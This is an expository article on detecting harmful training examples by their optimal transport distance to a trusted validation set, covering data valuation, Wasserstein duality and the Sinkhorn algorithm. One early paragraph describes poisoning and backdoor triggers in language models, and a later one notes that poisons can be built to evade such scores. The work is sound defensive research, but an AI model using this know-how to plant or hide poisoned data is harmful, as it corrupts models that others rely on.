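# Optimal transport distance to a clean validation set as a measure of training data quality

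## Scoring training examples against a clean validation set

Large training sets usually contain some examples that harm the model, such as mislabeled photographs, damaged recordings, or text that somebody planted on purpose. One way to find them is to measure the optimal transport distance between the training set and a validation set, a smaller collection of examples that people have checked and trust. The method treats both sets as weight spread over points in space, and the distance is the minimum cost of moving one onto the other. Each training example is scored by how much it adds to this distance, and the highest-scoring examples are suspected of being harmful. Most work on this method dates from 2023 or later. The main alternative is older and relies on training models with and without the example in question.

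### Bad examples and trusted ones

Since 2015 researchers have tested document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report on a team that looked at every page and found a bad label on about 10.5% of them. Of all the pages, 3.84% belonged in a different category, 5.17% fitted none of the 16, and 1.49% fitted two or more. The mistakes were not random, since 84% of the pages that the team moved out of "letter" were memos.

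*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) lists automatic labelling, labelling by non-experts and deliberate corruption by adversaries as sources of wrong labels. Irrelevant items, which fit no category, are a separate problem. They are common in data collected from the web, where a search for "glasses" returns both eyeglasses and drinking glasses. An example can also have a correct label but bad features (the pixels, words or measurements that make up its content), as when a failing camera sensor produces noisy images.

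Planted examples are the hardest case because someone is trying to hide them. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture or an odd phrase in a prompt, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to teach language models to produce gibberish after a trigger, at every size tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so reading a random sample is very unlikely to find them.

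Checking every example in a large dataset is rarely practical, but a small trusted set is often within reach. Seven undergraduate volunteers took roughly two years to review RVL-CDIP, but at the same pace they would have reviewed 2,000 pages in about four days. In *LAVA*, Just, Kang and colleagues (2023) quote a crowdsourcing price of $12 per thousand labels, so labeling a validation set of 10,000 images would cost $120. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) also describes a small trusted set as cheap to acquire and highly valuable.

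According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), people typically have only a noisy validation sample from the same source as the training data, because a clean one would need manual labelling of its own. An official validation split may be nearly clean or contain many errors, depending on the dataset. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a fresh human relabelling and counted 11.1% of them as wrong. A similar comparison with human votes gave 0.8% for the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

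Several popular tools look for label errors without trusted examples. They train a model on the suspect data and flag labels that differ from its predictions. Larson and Leach explain why this fails on RVL-CDIP. The tools rely on errors being rare, so that the model learns mostly from correct labels. When a third of the "letters" have bad labels, and the errors follow the same pattern throughout, the model learns the mistaken convention and predicts the wrong labels with high confidence. A random sample of the same dataset would not work as a clean reference set, because it has the same errors. The reference set has to come from outside the dataset, or someone has to relabel it.

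### Values that depend on a trained model

Data valuation assigns each training example a value. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes this value as a measure of how much the example contributes to the model's behaviour on validation data. People use these values to clean datasets, set prices in data markets and trace a model's failures to their source. A harmful example should get a low or negative value.

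The most literal way to get the number is leave-one-out retraining. Write D for the training set and U(D) for the accuracy, on the validation set, of a model trained on D. The value of an example z is then

value(z) = U(D) − U(D without z).

Scoring each example by retraining the model without it takes one extra training run per example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, at ten minutes a run, that is nearly a year of computing. The scores are also unreliable, because removing one image changes accuracy very little, and randomness in training makes accuracy vary somewhat even between runs on identical data.

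Leave-one-out also undervalues redundant examples. Suppose a training set consists of two identical examples, and the model is right 50% of the time with no data and 90% of the time with either example or both. Removing either example leaves accuracy at 90%, so leave-one-out gives each a value of zero, although together they are responsible for the whole improvement.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging. Imagine adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time, in some order, and recording how much accuracy rises when z arrives. The Shapley value of z is the mean of that rise over all possible orders:

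value(z) = (1/N!) × the sum, over all orders of the N examples, of [U(examples before z, plus z) − U(examples before z)].

In the small case above, a adds 40 points of accuracy when it comes first and none when it comes second, so its value is 20 points, and so is b's. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, brought this value to machine learning. They proved that it is the only rule, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and when the performance measure is a sum of parts, an example's value is the sum of its values for those parts. They also tested it on three datasets with wrong labels, and mislabelled examples were among the least valuable in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier)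 but only about as well as random inspection with the other two models.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the accuracy of a model trained on every subset of the data, and even 20 examples have more than a million subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples and stop adding examples in each order once accuracy is close to its final level, treating the rest as contributing nothing. This still requires training many models. When Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven valuation methods in *OpenDataVal*, they allowed 1,000 trained models for each of several methods that need repeated training, even though the training sets had only 1,000 examples.

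Shapley values are faster to compute for a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by a vote among the K training examples closest to it. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* that, when the votes count equally, the exact values can be calculated by sorting the training examples by their distance from a validation item. For N training examples, the computation time grows as N log N instead of exponentially, and they ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. However, the values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier and may not carry over to a neural network.

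Influence functions take a different route and estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining at all. Train the model once, then calculate how its parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less, and how that shift would alter the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on a validation example v. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made the technique practical for modern models. Their formula for the effect of giving z slightly more weight is

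influence(z, v) = −∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z amounts to lowering its weight by 1/N. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched the results of real retraining.

But the derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is usually untrue for neural networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the method still works on language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments). They chose a property that the models learn from identifiable sentences, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and trained one model with those sentences and one without to confirm that the knowledge came from them. Then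 they checked whether influence scores identified the same sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property.

All of these values depend on the model as well as the data. Ghorbani and Zou consider this "reasonable and desirable", since an example may well matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network. Just and colleagues object that buyers often need to price or choose data before anyone has settled on a model, and Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, add that model-based scores can flip when the model or its settings change. Dependence on the model makes sense for paying contributors to a specific product that uses that model. It is mostly a nuisance for finding errors, because a memo with the label "letter" is mislabelled whichever model is used.

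### Comparing two distributions

The alternative does not use the model's accuracy. Each example in a training set of N examples gets a weight, called its mass, of 1/N. The masses add up to one, so they form a probability distribution, the empirical distribution of the dataset. The validation set gets an empirical distribution in the same way. Each image has a mass of 0.00002 in a training set of 50,000 images and 0.0001 in a validation set of 10,000, but the total mass of each set is one, so datasets of different sizes can be compared.

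Measuring the distance between the two distributions requires a distance between individual examples. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because two photographs of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel. The usual solution is to compare embeddings, the vectors of numbers a neural network uses to represent examples. A well-trained network places similar things near each other. Jiang and colleagues used a network that others had trained on ImageNet to convert each CIFAR-10 image into 2,048 numbers, and a language model to convert each text into 768 numbers.

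Now suppose the validation set has 100 checked photographs of cats and dogs, and the training set has 1,000 photographs, of which 30 show trucks. The trucks lie far from every validation photograph in the embedding, so they account for much of the difference between the two distributions despite holding only 3% of the training mass. Moving a little more mass onto a truck, taken evenly from the other photographs, increases the distance between the distributions, while moving it onto an ordinary cat barely changes the distance or reduces it. A photograph's score is the rate at which the distance changes as mass moves onto it. Unlike a data value, the score is high for a suspect example and low for a good one.

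Scoring data by optimal transport distance does not require training a model on the data and then retraining it with pieces missing. It does require a neural network to produce the embedding, and if that network cannot tell trucks from cats, the scores will be useless. Just and colleagues trained theirs on the validation set itself. The scores are therefore independent of the model that someone will eventually train, but not of models altogether. They also follow a different rule of value from Shapley's, rather than estimating Shapley values with less computation, as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) makes clear about retraining-free methods in general.

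Researchers test the scores by corrupting some examples on purpose and checking how many of them rank among the worst. The detection rate is the share of all bad examples found by inspecting the worst-ranked examples, up to a stated budget. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 100 of them bad, and someone inspects the 200 with the highest scores. If 80 of the bad examples are among those 200, the detection rate is 80% at a budget of 20%. Inspecting 200 at random would find about 20% of the bad examples. Precision, the share of inspected examples that are bad, is 40% here. Just and colleagues define detection rate in words that describe precision, but the results they report are mostly shares of the bad examples found.

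This kind of score requires a choice of distance. Transport methods use the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of moving one distribution's mass onto the other's. Zhu and colleagues prefer the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities between examples. Either distance, if computed from images alone, will miss a good photograph of a cat labeled "dog", because the image itself resembles correctly labeled cat photographs. The calculation therefore has to include labels.

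Scoring examples with this distance also requires choosing a derivative. Slightly changing an example's mass is not the same as deleting the example, and any mass added to one example must come from the others. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual shortcut for the Wasserstein distance ranks examples in a noticeably different order than actual removal would.

A high score doesn't always mean that an example is bad. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog at night will score high if the validation set has only dogs in daylight. Methods that rely on model errors can also flag good examples. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong were mislabelled, which means the other 39% were labelled correctly. Bad examples can also score low, because an attacker who knows about the score can build poisoned examples that lie close to clean data, as Just and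 colleagues concede.

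## The Wasserstein distance between two finite datasets

Transport scores are a by-product of computing a Wasserstein distance. In a small example, three training points lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, each with mass 1/3, and two validation points lie at 0 and 2, each with mass 1/2. In a real dataset the points would be embeddings with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the definitions would be the same.

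### Moving one dataset onto the other

The calculation starts from the ground cost C_ij, the cost of moving one unit of mass from training example i to validation example j. Here it is simply the distance |x − y| between the two points:

| | Validation 0 | Validation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training 5 | 5 | 3 |

For embeddings, a common choice is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, or its square. In *Learn Less, Evolve More*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead represent each example by the gradient of a small language model's loss on it. They scale every gradient to length one, so the squared distance between two examples is at most 4.

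A transport plan is a table P with the same shape as the cost table, where P_ij is the mass that goes from training example i to validation example j. No entry can be negative. All of the mass has to leave each training example, and each validation example has to receive exactly its own mass. With N training and M validation examples, this means

P_i1 + … + P_iM = 1/N for every row i,

P_1j + … + P_Nj = 1/M for every column j.

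The cost of a plan is the sum of C_ij × P_ij over all i and j. Finding the plan with the lowest cost is a linear programme, because the cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of P. Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in 1781, when he asked how to move earth from excavations to embankments with the least work. Around 1940 Leonid Kantorovich let the mass at one place split among several destinations, which turned Monge's problem into a linear programme.

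A valid plan always exists, because each training example's mass can be spread evenly over the validation examples. In the small example, each entry of this plan would be 1/6 and the cost would be 2. This plan is wasteful because some mass moves from 0 to 2 while other mass moves from 5 to 0.

To do better, cut the mass into equal pieces. Six pieces of 1/6 work here, since each training point then has two pieces and each validation point has three. The training pieces lie at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5 and the validation pieces at 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that on a line it is optimal to match the sorted masses from left to right, as long as the cost is a convex function of the displacement. The six pairs then cost 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the total is 8 × 1/6 = 4/3. Written as a plan:

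| | To validation 0 | To validation 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| From training 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| From training 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Column sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Cutting points into pieces also works in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 training photographs and 100 validation photographs, you can make ten copies of each validation photograph and find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. But points in higher dimensions have no sorted order to follow, so you have to search for this matching.

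### The p-th root

When the ground cost is a distance d raised to a power p ≥ 1, the p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p = (the minimum over all plans P of Σ d(x_i, y_j)^p × P_ij)^(1/p).

The example above has p = 1, so W_1 = 4/3. For p = 2 the same plan is optimal, the six pairs cost 0, 0, 1, 1, 9 and 9, and W_2 = √(20/6) ≈ 1.83. Larger powers emphasize distant points more. The training point at 5 accounts for 75% of the total cost when p = 1 and 90% when p = 2.

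The root puts the result back into the units of the original distance. It also makes W_p a true distance between distributions, so it is zero only when the two are identical and it obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B). Without the root, the triangle inequality can fail. For example, if three datasets each have a single point, at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances of the two short steps add up to 2, but the squared distance of the direct move is 4.

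### The dual problem

A second linear programme has the same answer, and its solution contains the potentials that the scores use. To derive it, drop the row and column constraints and add a charge for breaking them. Let f_i be the charge for each unit of mass missing from row i, and g_j the charge for each unit missing from column j. The quantity to minimise becomes

Σ C_ij P_ij + Σ f_i (1/N − sum of row i) + Σ g_j (1/M − sum of column j).

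A valid plan has nothing missing and pays no charge. So for any choice of f and g, the minimum of this expression over all non-negative tables P is at most the cost of the cheapest valid plan. Collecting the terms that contain P gives

(average of f) + (average of g) + Σ P_ij (C_ij − f_i − g_j).

If f_i + g_j is larger than C_ij for some pair, then raising P_ij without limit pushes the expression towards minus infinity, and the bound is useless. If f_i + g_j is at most C_ij for every pair, the best choice is to set P to zero everywhere, which leaves the two averages. Every such f and g therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of transport. The dual problem is to find the highest one:

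maximise (average of f) + (average of g), subject to f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for all i and j.

The highest lower bound equals the minimum transport cost, by strong duality for linear programs.

### Potentials as prices

The potentials f_i and g_j are easiest to think of as prices. Suppose a haulage firm offers to move the mass for you, charging f_i per unit to collect from training example i and g_j per unit to deliver to validation example j. You will accept only if no route costs more than moving the mass yourself, so f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for every i and j. The firm's revenue is the average of f plus the average of g. By duality, the most it can earn equals the cost of your cheapest transport plan. A negative price means the firm pays you for that end of the journey.

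For any valid plan and any acceptable prices,

(cost of P) − (average of f) − (average of g) = Σ P_ij (C_ij − f_i − g_j).

No term on the right can be negative. When the plan and the prices are both optimal, the left side is zero, so every term on the right must be zero. So f_i + g_j = C_ij wherever the plan moves mass, while on unused routes the prices can add up to less than C_ij. This is called complementary slackness. If the firm charged less than C_ij on a route that you use, its revenue would be less than your cost.

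Conversely, *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) proves that if a valid plan and acceptable prices fit together in this way, both are optimal. This makes an answer easy to check, however you found it.

In the example, the plan uses four routes, and they determine the prices once one price is known. Set the price at validation point 0 to zero. The route from training 0 to validation 0 costs 0, so f = 0 there. The route from 1 to 0 costs 1, so f = 1 at training point 1. That point also sends mass to validation point 2 at a cost of 1, so the price at validation point 2 has to be 1 − 1 = 0. Finally, the route from 5 to 2 costs 3, so f = 3 at training point 5. The potentials are

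f = (0, 1, 3) and g = (0, 0).

The two unused routes also satisfy the constraint. From 0 to 2, f and g sum to 0, which is below the cost of 2. From 5 to 0, they sum to 3, which is below the cost of 5. The average of f is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 4/3 and the average of g is 0, so the dual value is 4/3, equal to the cost of the plan.

Setting one of the f or g values to zero was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every f and subtracting 10 from every g would still satisfy the constraints and leave the total unchanged, and in some datasets the values can vary in other ways too.

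When the data lie on a line and p = 1, there is a third way to compute the distance. Each dataset's cumulative distribution function gives the share of its mass at or to the left of each position. The distance is the area between the two curves, because any surplus of training mass on the left of a position has to cross it to reach the right, and mass from the right has to cross it to fill any shortage.

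| Interval | Training share | Validation share | Gap × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 |
| 1 to 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 |
| 2 to 5 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 |

The total is again 4/3.

### Datasets with no points in common

Two photographs almost never have identical embeddings, so a training set and a validation set usually share no points. Some familiar ways of comparing distributions then fail to measure how far apart the datasets are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and it is infinite whenever the first distribution has mass where the second has none. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in mass at each point. It equals 1, its maximum, for any two datasets with no common point, however far apart the points are.

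The small example shows the difference when the third training point moves from 5 to another value. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) values in the table use a Gaussian kernel, in which the similarity of points x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/2).

| Position of the third training point | 2.1 | 5 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
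| MMD | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein distance, p = 1 | 0.37 | 1.33 | 166.33 |

Total variation is below 1 here only because both datasets have a point at 0. It stays at 0.67 even when the third point is very close to the validation point at 2. MMD responds to distance, but once the third point is several units from everything else, its similarity to the validation data is practically zero. Moving it further away then changes MMD very little, whereas the Wasserstein distance keeps growing. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) mentions as an advantage that the Wasserstein distance is generally finite for distributions that do not overlap.

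Peyré explains these differences by writing three of the measures in the same form. Each is the largest possible gap between a function's average over the training set and its average over the validation set, and only the permitted functions differ. For W_1, the function's values at two points may differ by at most the distance between the points. In the example, the function that gives the largest gap has the values 0, 1, 0 and 3 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 5, so it averages 4/3 over the training set and 0 over the validation set. For total variation, the function has to stay between fixed bounds but can jump freely. For MMD, it has to be smooth in a sense that depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel it also has to stay between fixed bounds, which is why MMD levels off. With the kernel −|x − y|, MMD would keep growing.

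Because the cost grows without limit, a badly corrupted recording that lands far from all clean ones stands out clearly. However, one extreme vector can account for most of the distance, and the result changes whenever the embedding stretches or shrinks some direction. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as Li and colleagues do, limits the cost.

### The cost of an exact solution

On a line, exact transport takes little more time than sorting the points. In higher dimensions it is much harder. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, the cost table has 500 million entries, or 2 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the plan has just as many unknowns. Peyré proves that there is always an optimal plan with at most N + M − 1 non-zero entries, which would be 59,999 here (and 4 in the small example), but it is difficult to find which entries those are.

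*A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* (2025) connects the linear programme to minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible. A standard exact method for such problems, the network simplex, starts from any valid plan with few routes and improves it one route at a time. Suppose the current plan in the example sends all the mass at 0 to 0 and all the mass at 1 to 2, and splits the mass at 5 equally between the two validation points, for a total cost of 5/3. The potentials f = (0, 3, 5) and g = (0, −2) add up to the cost of each route in use. On the unused route from 1 to 0 they add up to 3, but the route costs only 1, so each unit of mass sent that way saves 2. To keep the row and column sums right, the algorithm also has to send less from 1 to 2, more from 5 to 2 and less from 5 to 0. It can shift 1/6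 before the route from 5 to 0 is empty, which lowers the cost by 1/3 to 4/3. The updated potentials don't add up to more than the cost of any route, so the algorithm stops and returns them with the plan.

According to Peyré, the network simplex is among the most effective exact solvers for medium-sized problems, although its number of steps can grow exponentially in contrived cases. Other algorithms have better guarantees. For two sets of equal size, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching in time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling both sets can make it take eight times as long. Most work on scoring data therefore uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves a slightly altered problem much faster.

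### How far apart two clean samples are

Even a perfectly clean training set will lie at some distance from the validation set, because both are finite samples. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, worked out how quickly a sample of N points approaches the distribution it came from. For p = 1, and as long as extreme values are rare enough, the expected distance shrinks at least as fast as

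- N^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- N^(−1/2) × log(1 + N) in two dimensions,
- N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, when d is 3 or more.

They also give an example showing why the last rate cannot be improved in general. The distribution is uniform over a cube, which is divided into N small cubes with sides proportional to N^(−1/d). With N random points, there is a fair chance that about half of the small cubes will be empty. Much of the mass in an empty cube then has to travel a distance of order N^(−1/d) to reach a sample point.

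Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many points in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. For the 2,048-dimensional image embeddings that Jiang and colleagues used, the factor would be 2^2048, a 617-digit number. Weed and Bach prove that the lower bound applies to every distribution on at most n points, not only to random samples, so choosing the validation images carefully would not avoid this problem.

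Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of directions in which the examples really vary, which can be far smaller than the length of the vector. The rate can also be much faster for small samples than for large ones. Suppose the data lie in m tight clusters of radius Δ, on a scale where no two points are more than 1 apart. Up to a sample size of m/(2Δ)², the expected W_1 is then at most 12 × √(m/n), whatever the dimension. With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this holds for samples of up to 25,000 points, and within that range quadrupling the sample size halves the bound. The bound is loose (0.38 for 10,000 points, when the largest possible distance is 1), but the rate is that of a one-dimensional problem. An embedding that gathers each class of image into a compact group comes close to this case, but raw pixels usually do not.

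*Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) points out that such rates also limit the error in estimating the distance between two distributions from samples. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the samples differs from the distance between their sources by at most the sum of the two sampling errors. A transport distance of 0.3 therefore does not show by itself that a training set is bad. It should be compared with the distance between two clean samples of the same sizes, which might be 0.29.

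Clusters also add their own sampling error, which directly affects the dual potentials. Fournier and Guillin consider a distribution with half its mass at one point and half at another. The distance from a sample to this distribution is the gap between the points multiplied by the error in the sample's proportions, which shrinks only as N^(−1/2) in any dimension. Suppose all cat photographs share one embedding and all dog photographs share another, and the training set is 60% cats while the validation set is 50% cats. A tenth of the mass has to move from cats to dogs, although every photograph is fine. By complementary slackness, the dual potential of every training cat then exceeds that of every training dog by the full distance between the two groups.

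## Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn algorithm

Entropic regularisation adds a penalty to the cost of a transport plan. The penalty is zero for the plan that spreads each training example's mass evenly over the validation examples, and it grows as the plan becomes more selective. The solution is a compromise between the evenly spread plan and the lowest-cost one, and the Sinkhorn algorithm is a simple way to find it. *Computational Optimal Transport* traces the idea to traffic modelling in 1969, when researchers wanted to explain why real journeys use more routes than the lowest-cost plan would. Cuturi (2013) brought the idea to machine learning in *Sinkhorn Distances* and found the algorithm more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers for large problems on the same processor.

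### The regularised problem

Write a_i = 1/N for the mass of training example i and b_j = 1/M for the mass of validation example j. The evenly spread plan, written a⊗b, has the entries a_i × b_j. The regularised problem is to find the valid plan P that minimises

Σ C_ij P_ij + ε × KL(P | a⊗b), where KL(P | a⊗b) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, this time between two plans, and it is always finite because a⊗b has no zero entries. The penalty's strength is set by ε ≥ 0, which has the same units as the ground cost, so ε = 1 is strong if typical costs are around 1 and weak if they are around 100.

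To find the form of the solution, add the charges f_i and g_j for missing mass, as in the dual of the exact problem. The slope of the total with respect to one entry P_ij is then

C_ij + ε log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)) + ε − f_i − g_j.

At the minimum this slope is zero. The lone ε is the same for every entry, so it can go into the f values, and solving for P_ij gives

P_ij = a_i b_j exp((f_i + g_j − C_ij)/ε).

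Every entry of the transport plan is positive, so each training example sends some mass to every validation example. The formula also reduces the number of unknowns from N × M to N + M. For 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images, that is 60,000 potentials instead of 500 million entries.

The dual problem changes in a matching way. The potentials maximise

(average of f) + (average of g) − ε × (Σ a_i b_j exp((f_i + g_j − C_ij)/ε) − 1).

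The sum of f and g may now exceed the cost of moving mass between two points, but the last term grows exponentially with the excess. At the optimum, the sum in the last term equals the total mass of the plan, which is 1, so the term vanishes and the regularised value is again the average of f plus the average of g.

### The Sinkhorn updates

The potentials still have to give the right row and column sums. Suppose g is known. Row i has to add up to a_i, so

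exp(f_i/ε) × Σ_j b_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε) = 1,

which gives f_i directly:

f_i = −ε log Σ_j b_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε).

The same argument for the columns gives

g_j = −ε log Σ_i a_i exp((f_i − C_ij)/ε).

The Sinkhorn algorithm starts from any values and alternates between these two updates. Each update corrects one set of sums and slightly disturbs the other. The disturbance shrinks until both sets are right.

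In the example with training points at 0, 1 and 5 and validation points at 0 and 2, let ε = 1 and start from f = (0, 0, 0). The first update gives g = (0.78, 1.69), the second gives f = (−0.38, −0.34, 1.95), and the third gives g = (1.10, 1.45). The gap between the two g values shrinks from 0.91 to 0.35, and one more iteration reduces it to 0.13. After ten iterations it is about 0.0002.

The gap goes to zero because the example is symmetric. The cost of going to validation point 0 minus the cost of going to 2 is −2, 0 and 2 for the three training points, so neither validation point needs a higher price. Adding a constant to f and subtracting it from g still changes nothing, so we can set g = (0, 0). The update for f then gives

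f = (0.566, 1, 3.566).

The plan follows from the formula for P_ij:

| | To validation 0 | To validation 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training 0 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.333 |
| From training 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| From training 5 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| Column sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The transport cost is 1.492 and the penalty adds 0.219, so the regularised value is 1.711, which is also the average of f. The exact distance was 1.333.

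Programs differ in which of these numbers they return. Cuturi uses the cost of the plan alone, 1.492. Cuturi also writes the penalty as −ε h(P), where h(P) = −Σ P_ij log P_ij is the entropy of P. The minimising plan is the same, because KL(P | a⊗b) = h(a) + h(b) − h(P) and the first two terms don't depend on P. But the minimum is lower by ε × (h(a) + h(b)), or 1.792 here, so a program that returns the entropy version would give −0.081. With equal masses, the potentials only shift by a constant, so the ranking of the training examples doesn't change.

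### Choosing ε

The example can be solved for any ε, since g = (0, 0) always works:

| ε | f at 0 | f at 1 | f at 5 | Cost of plan | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit at 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 1 | 3.069 | 1.333 | 1.380 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 1 | 3.566 | 1.492 | 1.711 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 1 | 3.950 | 1.934 | 1.967 |
| limit at infinity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

As ε goes to 0, the largest term dominates the sum in the update, and f_i approaches the minimum over j of C_ij − g_j. This is the largest value of f_i that the exact problem allows, and the potentials (0, 1, 3) are the exact ones. *Computational Optimal Transport* proves that if several plans are optimal, the regularised plan converges to the one with the highest entropy.

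As ε goes to infinity, the plan approaches a⊗b, and f_i approaches the mean cost from training example i to the validation set, up to a constant. The training points at 0 and 1 then tie, although the one at 0 coincides with a validation point. Ranking by mean cost can even put a bad example ahead of a good one. Suppose the ground cost is squared distance and the validation set consists of two equal clusters at 0 and 10. A stray training example at 5 has a mean cost of 25, while an example at 0 that matches a cluster exactly has a mean cost of 50.

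A small ε is therefore better in principle, and we can bound how far the regularised value is from the exact one. The exact plan is one of the candidates in the regularised problem, so the minimum is at most the exact cost plus ε times that plan's divergence from a⊗b. That divergence is at most the smaller of log N and log M, so with 10,000 validation images the regularised value is at most 9.2ε too high.

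Since ε has the units of the cost, a sensible choice depends on the typical cost. Cuturi tried values from 1/11 to 1/5 of the median cost when classifying handwritten digits, and 1/9 was most often the best. The regularised distance gave fewer classification errors than the exact one. It stayed about 10% above the exact distance even with very small ε, which Cuturi did not consider a problem. In the small example the median cost is 1.5, so taking 1/9 of it gives ε = 1/6, and the plan's cost then exceeds 4/3 by less than 0.00001.

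Some applications can't tolerate the spreading of mass that entropic regularisation causes. González-Sanz, del Barrio and Nutz (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Quadratically Regularized Optimal Transport*, mention blurring in image processing as an example. They instead study a penalty on the squares of P_ij / (a_i b_j), which leaves most routes unused when ε is small. This penalty also avoids the exponentially large and small numbers that make the Sinkhorn updates numerically unstable.

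### Why small ε needs logarithms

Many programs run the algorithm on u_i = exp(f_i/ε) and v_j = exp(g_j/ε). If K is the table with the entries exp(−C_ij/ε), the updates become

u_i = 1 / Σ_j K_ij b_j v_j and v_j = 1 / Σ_i K_ij a_i u_i.

These are multiplications of a table by a vector, which graphics processors do extremely fast. But when ε is small, the entries of K can be too small for the computer to store. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, or e^−103. With ε = 0.02, the row of K for the training point at 5 contains e^−250 and e^−150. The computer rounds both to zero, so the update for u divides by zero. With 64-bit numbers, the same failure occurs once ε falls below about 0.004.

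The first row to fail belongs to the training example farthest from the validation set, which is the kind of example the method is meant to find.

The solution is to store f and g themselves and to take out the largest exponent before summing. Let m be the largest value of (g_j − C_ij)/ε over all j. Then

f_i = −ε × (m + log Σ_j b_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε − m)).

For the training point at 5 with ε = 0.02 and g = (0, 0), the exponents are −250 and −150, so m = −150. The sum becomes 0.5 × (e^−100 + 1), which is almost exactly 0.5, and f = 0.02 × (150 + log 2) = 3.014. Rounding e^−100 to zero would have almost no effect on the result. Each iteration takes longer, however, because it computes an exponential instead of one multiplication for every entry of the table.

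### Time and memory

Each of the two updates goes through the whole N × M table once. For 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images, an iteration takes about a billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor does in well under a second. The potentials take up less than a megabyte, so the cost table uses nearly all the memory. Recomputing the costs from the embeddings as needed saves memory but takes longer. Much larger datasets require splitting the training set into batches.

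The number of iterations is harder to predict. *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that each iteration multiplies the error in the potentials by at most λ², where λ depends on the costs and on ε. The error is the spread of the differences between the current and correct potentials, so adding a constant to the potentials doesn't change it. In the small example, λ = tanh(1/ε). With ε = 1, the guaranteed factor is 0.58, and the actual factor is 0.39 once the potentials are close to correct. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed factor is 0.99999999, which is too close to 1 to be useful, but the actual factor is 0.67.

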